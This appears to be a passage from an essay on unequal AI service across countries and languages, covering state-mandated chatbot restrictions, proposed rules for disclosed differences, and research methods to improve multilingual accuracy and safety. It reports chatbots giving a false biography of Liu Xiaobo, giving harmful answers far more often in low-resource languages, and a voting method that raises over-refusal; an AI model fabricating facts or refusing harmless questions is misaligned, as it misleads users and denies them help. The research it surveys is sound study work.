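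A local law can at most justify restrictions for the people under that law. China's measures cover only services to the public in China, but anyone can download many Chinese models. If the restrictions are in the model itself, a teacher in Dodoma who asks about Liu Xiaobo could get an answer restricted by rules that neither her parliament nor her school adopted. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the refusal comes from the models and how much from filters on the companies' own services, which a downloaded model wouldn't include.

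An official who must withhold a file should not lie about it, since she can say that she isn't allowed to release it. If she denies that the file exists or hands over a forged one, she is no longer serving the applicant at all. The answer that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist is like the forged file. The best argument for OpenAI's flags is that they resemble the honest refusal.

### A rule and where it fails

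These considerations suggest that a developer may give people in different countries different answers if the difference is lawful, disclosed, and not about facts.

The rule handles several cases well. It allows the two notice periods, since both are true and a good answer names the country. It allows a chatbot in Germany to decline to write a leaflet denying the Holocaust, as long as it says why. It forbids the false biography of Liu Xiaobo and the student's history that leaves out the massacre, even if they are flagged.

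A developer that applies different content rules in different countries should have to show that the law where the user lives requires the difference. It isn't enough for the difference to be lawful, because nearly everything a company chooses to do is lawful, including an American model's refusal to help someone in Shanghai with a petition. Requiring this would also discourage companies from blocking more than they must. They have reason to block too much when a regulator punishes them for what they let through but not for what they wrongly block.

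The ban on differences about facts is too strict in some cases. The name of a woman who has reported a rape is a fact, but English law forbids publishing it during her lifetime. The old bankruptcy that Google hides in Paris and the recipe for a nerve agent are also facts. In other cases the ban is too lenient. Thailand punishes insults to its king with up to 15 years in prison. A chatbot that declined to help a Thai user criticise him, and told her why, would comply with the ban because criticism is opinion, but she would have lost her say on how her country is governed.

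A better rule would protect the facts and arguments people need in order to look after themselves or judge those in power. It would cover the massacre, the petition, the king and the dose of paracetamol, but not a private person's bankruptcy. Some cases would remain hard, such as a politician's old bankruptcy, which may matter to voters.

People also disagree about what the facts are. Russia and Ukraine each claim Crimea, and a rule about facts doesn't tell a developer how to draw the border. The developer can report in Moscow, Kyiv and Delhi alike that Russia controls the peninsula and that most countries recognise it as Ukrainian, though Russian law may not permit that answer. The choice of which facts to include is even harder to police, because an account of the war can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Buyl and colleagues doubt that complete neutrality is possible, but a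 developer can at least compare its answers across countries and languages, and explain differences that local law doesn't require.

Disclosing a restriction can itself be illegal. From September 2023 to July 2025, an English court order forbade anyone to report that the British government had leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, or that the order existed. The order was meant to protect the applicants from the Taliban, and a notice saying "omitted by court order" might have led people to the leak. It also spared ministers nearly two years of questions about the leak. A secret restriction may be justified for a while when lives depend on it, but only if an independent court keeps reviewing it and the public eventually learns of it.

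If OpenAI leaves a country lawfully and announces its departure, it satisfies all three parts of the rule, because it has disclosed the difference and altered no fact. But the mother in Tehran is worse off with no chatbot than with one that answers her medical questions and openly declines some political ones. A developer that can't obey both the local law and a rule about facts therefore shouldn't assume that leaving is more ethical. Users will usually be better off if it stays, provided the law requires only omissions that it can flag. It should leave if the law requires it to lie or to name people who asked forbidden questions.

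## Attempts to narrow the gaps

Closing a competence gap takes more work than stopping a system from giving Iranians curt answers, which requires no new training text. A few commercial models already do nearly as well in many EU languages as in English, although critics of a duty of equal service doubt that the work can succeed or expect it to make performance in English worse. In experiments that test particular methods on smaller open-weight models, the gains are often large in the languages that developers include and close to zero in those they leave out. Where researchers also measured English, scores fell by up to about a tenth, and in some cases not at all.

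### More text in the language

The most direct method is to continue a finished model's initial training with text in the neglected languages. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AfriqueLLM* for 20 African languages, using about 25 billion tokens. They repeated text in the rarer languages several times, and mixed in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to keep the models from getting worse at those languages. They also added code, mathematics and some text that GPT-4.1 had translated from English. The table shows average test scores before and after. The English average covers a slightly different set of tests, so the changes in scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

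| Model | African languages, before | After | English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Llama's English score fell by 11%. The smaller Qwen kept its English score and improved more than Llama in the African languages, so improving a model in other languages doesn't have to make it worse in English.

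Wolof was missing from the original 20 languages. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026), the project excluded languages for which it couldn't collect 90 million tokens. Yu and colleagues later extended the training of a small Qwen 3.5 model to 50 languages, and could test five of the new ones: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Training on the first 20 had not improved the average score for these five, which was 32.3 before and 32.0 after. Including them in the training raised it to 48.6 and, at least at this scale, did not measurably lower the average for the original 20, which stayed at 58.3.

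These models aren't chatbots yet, because they haven't had the second round of training, for which African languages have very few examples. Training also does little for some languages. In *The African Languages Lab* (2025), further training raised a model's translation scores in 31 African languages by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation. The average started at 2.3, so the translations were still poor, and Fon, Wolof and Bambara improved little.

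#### Translated text

Machine translation can produce training text for languages that have little of their own. Yu and colleagues credit it with part of their gains, but their comparison offers only weak support. On the smallest Gemma model, adding translated text to a mixture that already had code and mathematics raised the translation score from 62.3 to 63.2 and barely changed the scores for maths and general knowledge. The translated text made up only about 1% of the mixture, so a larger share might do more. Quality also matters, since the 12B Gemma got slightly worse when they added sentence pairs from a noisy public collection, even after filtering them.

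Synthetic text can also pass on mistakes. If GPT-4.1 consistently picks the wrong Swahili word for a drug, a model trained on its translations will learn that word. A test translated by the same system would then mark the mistake as correct.

#### Regional models against global ones

The 14B Qwen that Yu and colleagues adapted outscored Google's Gemma 3 27B in the African languages, 63.6 to 60.7, though it is about half the size. Gemma still did better on knowledge, scoring 55.5 to 52.2 on translated exam questions. The largest commercial models are probably well ahead of both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.7% of a different selection of such questions correctly in Igbo, its worst language in the published results.

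The case for regional models therefore rests more on price and control than on accuracy. A clinic in Dodoma could run a 14B model on its own computer, without paying per token or needing a reliable connection. It should still check what the model inherited from its base model, since a Tanzanian assistant built on Qwen, a Chinese model, might have kept Chinese restrictions.

### Recording speech, and what it costs

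Text does little for people who speak their language but seldom write it. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of recordings in 27 African languages, which Google made with universities and other organisations in Africa. Speakers described pictures in their own words, and local experts transcribed part of what they said. The researchers trained three speech recognition models on 19 of the languages, using a separate copy of each model for each language, so the original models' English was unaffected.

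The word error rate is the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken, and it can exceed 100 because a system may insert words that nobody said. The rate fell from 122.5 to 51.2 for OpenAI's Whisper, from 98.1 to 43.4 for Google's Gemma 3n, and from 51.2 to 42.3 for Meta's MMS, which already covered most of these languages. These are big improvements, but the best system still made more than four mistakes in every ten words. The word error rate somewhat overstates the problem, since many of these languages build long words, and one wrong letter makes the whole word count as a mistake. The best error rate for letters was 12.2 per 100.

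African Next Voices, a similar project in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, has published enough to work out a price per speaker. The BBC's *How Africa is trying to close the AI language gap* puts the Gates Foundation's grant for it at $2.2 million. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reports that it collected 9,000 hours in 18 languages, including Hausa, which has more than 90 million speakers. Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026), in *AfriVoices-KE*, give numbers for the five Kenyan languages that add up to about 46 million, counting speakers in neighbouring countries. If we ignore the other twelve languages,

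$2.2 million ÷ 136 million speakers ≈ 1.6 cents per speaker

This assumes that the grant paid for everything. It probably didn't, since *African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025) names Meta as a second funder. But even if the $2.2 million had paid for the Kenyan recordings alone, the price would be about five cents per speaker. For an older project, the Mozilla Foundation announced $3.4 million for voice data in Swahili, which has an estimated 100 million speakers, so the price was a similar 3.4 cents per speaker.

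The calculation also includes every speaker as a beneficiary, though many have no suitable phone, and it covers only the data. Training, testing and running a good assistant would cost more, perhaps many times more. Still, a few cents per speaker is hardly an unreasonable cost for a developer that already sells its product in these countries.

### Working in English and translating back

A system can avoid much of the need for new data by translating the question into English, answering it in English and translating the answer back. This leaves the model unchanged, so English speakers lose nothing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model checked claims correctly 17.9% of the time in Romanian, 50.5% after translation into English, and 80% on English originals. Translation closed about half the gap with English. The same model's accuracy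 in Greek rose from 24.7% to 64.2%, while a Qwen model gained only four points in Greek and eight in Romanian.

Translating a request into English helps less as a model gets better at the original language. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that English translation helped most models but hurt Command R+, which was trained on more languages than the others. A developer can also translate only part of a request. *Beyond English* (2025) reports that this worked better than full translation in 92% of the languages tested, and better than leaving the request untranslated in 90%.

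Translation can remove details that affect the answer a dialect speaker needs. "My head be hurting" could easily become "my head hurts", and the system would again miss that the headaches recur. A safer design would keep the original next to the translation and use English mainly for facts that are the same everywhere, such as the four-gram limit.

#### Comparing answers across languages

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models*, went a step further and tried to improve safety and accuracy together. They first tested four models from 2023 and 2024 in 74 languages. The models gave harmful answers to about 1% of dangerous requests in English, French, Russian and Spanish, but to 27.7% in Bengali, Georgian, Nepali and Maithili. Their remedy, LDFighter, works as follows:

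1. Translate the question into *k* languages that the model handles well.
2. Ask the model the question in each of them.
3. Translate all the answers into English.
4. If any answer is a refusal on safety grounds, discard the others.
5. Of those that remain, choose the one most similar on average to the rest, and translate it back for the user if necessary.

With three languages, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 no longer gave any harmful answers, and Gemma's rate fell from 27.4% to 3.3%. The test used only 30 dangerous questions, so a model with a true rate of several per cent could still have given no harmful answers.

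Accuracy improved too, but voting contributed little to the gain. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro gave their best answers when LDFighter used English alone, which involves translation but no voting. Voting by similarity also seems badly suited to the paracetamol question. If two answers differ only in the dose, a program that compares whole texts will rate them as almost the same, so it could easily pick the wrong one.

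The rule about refusals is riskier than the results suggest. Dong and colleagues found few false refusals, but they looked for them among ordinary search questions. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of alarming-sounding but harmless questions in each language, independently. With three languages, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and with ten it is about 40%. Everyone would get the same service, but it would refuse more harmless questions than before, including those from English speakers. It would also be slow, since the method took 5 to 12 seconds per question even with one language.

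### Fairer tokenisers

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes one step in how developers build a tokeniser's list. The standard method repeatedly joins the most frequent pair in the whole sample. The paper's method applies the max-min rule at every step by finding the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content and then joining the most frequent pair in that language.

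On 30 languages, it cut inequality in token counts by 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007 on a scale where 0 means every language needs the same number. The total number of tokens across all the languages barely changed. English presumably needs slightly more than before, because it has fewer places in the list.

To check whether this harmed accuracy, the researchers trained small models with the old and new tokenisers. In English, the model with the old tokeniser scored 43.0% and one with a milder version of the new tokeniser scored 44.2%. This difference and most of the others were well within the margin of error. However, the test could have missed moderate harm, because guessing would have scored 35.5% in English, and in Bengali neither model clearly beat guessing.

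A developer has to choose the tokeniser before training the model, so this doesn't help anyone who uses today's systems. It is hard to see a good reason against doing it for the next model.

### Safety training in more languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. A developer might therefore cover a family of languages by training on a few of them. Larger models lost only a little general knowledge and fluency from the safety training.

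Researchers have also found ways to do without large sets of hand-written examples. Neuwinger and colleagues turned dangerous requests into templates, translated these into 60 languages, and filled the blanks with local terms, some harmful and some harmless. For example, the blank in "How do I make ___ at home?" could be filled with an explosive or a regional dish. Training on the completed prompts made models safer in languages other than English. The local versions also exposed failures that direct translations missed, so a developer that only translates its English safety tests will overestimate how safe its system is.

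*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the model learns from its own behaviour, so it needs no example answers in the target languages. Training on four languages also made the model safer in others, including low-resource ones, while preserving its general abilities. One version appeared to fail on 63.8% of dangerous requests in a low-resource language, but it gave unsafe answers to only 6.7% of the requests and unusable answers to the other 57.1%.

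Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, skipped the extra training. They put some of the layers, or stages of processing, from a model with English safety training into models specialised in low-resource languages. The combined models gave fewer harmful answers and did about as well on general tests. With all these methods, over-refusal seems a bigger danger than worse English, and a developer should measure it each time.

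### Communities that may not want collection

Recording a language requires the trust of its speakers, who may have good reasons to withhold it. Wanzare and colleagues paid contributors $16 per approved hour and obtained their consent, but many were uneasy about giving identity and phone numbers, and some doubted the project's intentions. Recruiting through respected local people helped.

Individual consent doesn't settle who should control the data collected. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) notes that communities have historically had little say over how others use their language data. It describes the Esethu licence, which emphasises community ownership, but the team released its own 3,000 hours of South African speech under an open licence that lets any company use it. Diack and colleagues left ownership with their African partners, though they also published the recordings.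 Open release gets the data into more products, including those of companies that will give nothing back. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, instead built its own speech recognition and kept control of the recordings.

A system that understands a minority's language can also help the police listen to that minority's phone calls. The Kenyan researchers prohibit the use of their recordings for surveillance, but that is unlikely to deter a government that wants to spy. If a community refuses the service for such reasons, a developer that doesn't support its language hasn't failed in its duty. It is harder to say what the developer owes a speaker who wants the service when her community's leaders don't.

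Data collection can also reproduce the inequality it is meant to reduce. In the Kenyan project, 64% of contributors had been to college or university and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school, partly because the app didn't work well on old, cheap phones. The people best represented are those most able to switch to English. The organisers also favoured dialects heard on the radio or in the news, and all the Somali recordings are in the northern variety.

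### Languages with very few speakers

Divided evenly, the $2.2 million comes to about $122,000 for each of the 18 languages. That is about six cents per speaker for Maasai, which has 2.1 million speakers, and $122 per speaker for a language with a thousand.

Even with enough money, a very small language may not have enough speakers to write the text needed. At two tokens per word, 500 speakers would each have to write 90,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, to reach the 90 million tokens that Yu and colleagues first required. Speech recognition can cover more languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a system for more than 1,600, though recognising words is much easier than giving good advice. The smallest languages may never reach parity, but their speakers could still have a guaranteed minimum, such as a few dozen recorded messages about emergencies and a way to reach a human interpreter.

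### What developers could do now

Publishing scores for every language a developer has tested costs almost nothing. Creating new tests costs a little more. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a project on Nigerian languages, paid translators $0.50 per sentence. At that rate, translating 500 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, would cost about $1,250 per language, not including the cost of checking the translations. Developers should publish scores for harmful answers and over-refusal as well as accuracy, and should include their cheaper models.

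Published scores would also make better warnings possible. A developer that knows its model is weak in Swahili can have a Swahili speaker write a short notice once and show it only with questions about subjects such as medicine or law. This doesn't require the model to detect its own mistakes. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) points out that mistakes in numbers, names of medicines and the word "not" can do serious harm even when the overall error rate looks fine. A notice to check the dose on the packet is therefore more useful than one that the answer may contain errors. None of the experiments above measured whether people act on such notices, so developers should test that before relying on them.

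Price differences are the easiest to remove, because a developer only has to change its price list. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are in English, and the same tasks cost 31% more in other languages, the median that Hakimov and colleagues found. Charging a single price per task that brought in the same revenue would raise prices by about 16% for English speakers and lower them by about 12% for everyone else. If English-speaking customers objected, the developer could cover the difference itself until its next tokeniser removed most of it.
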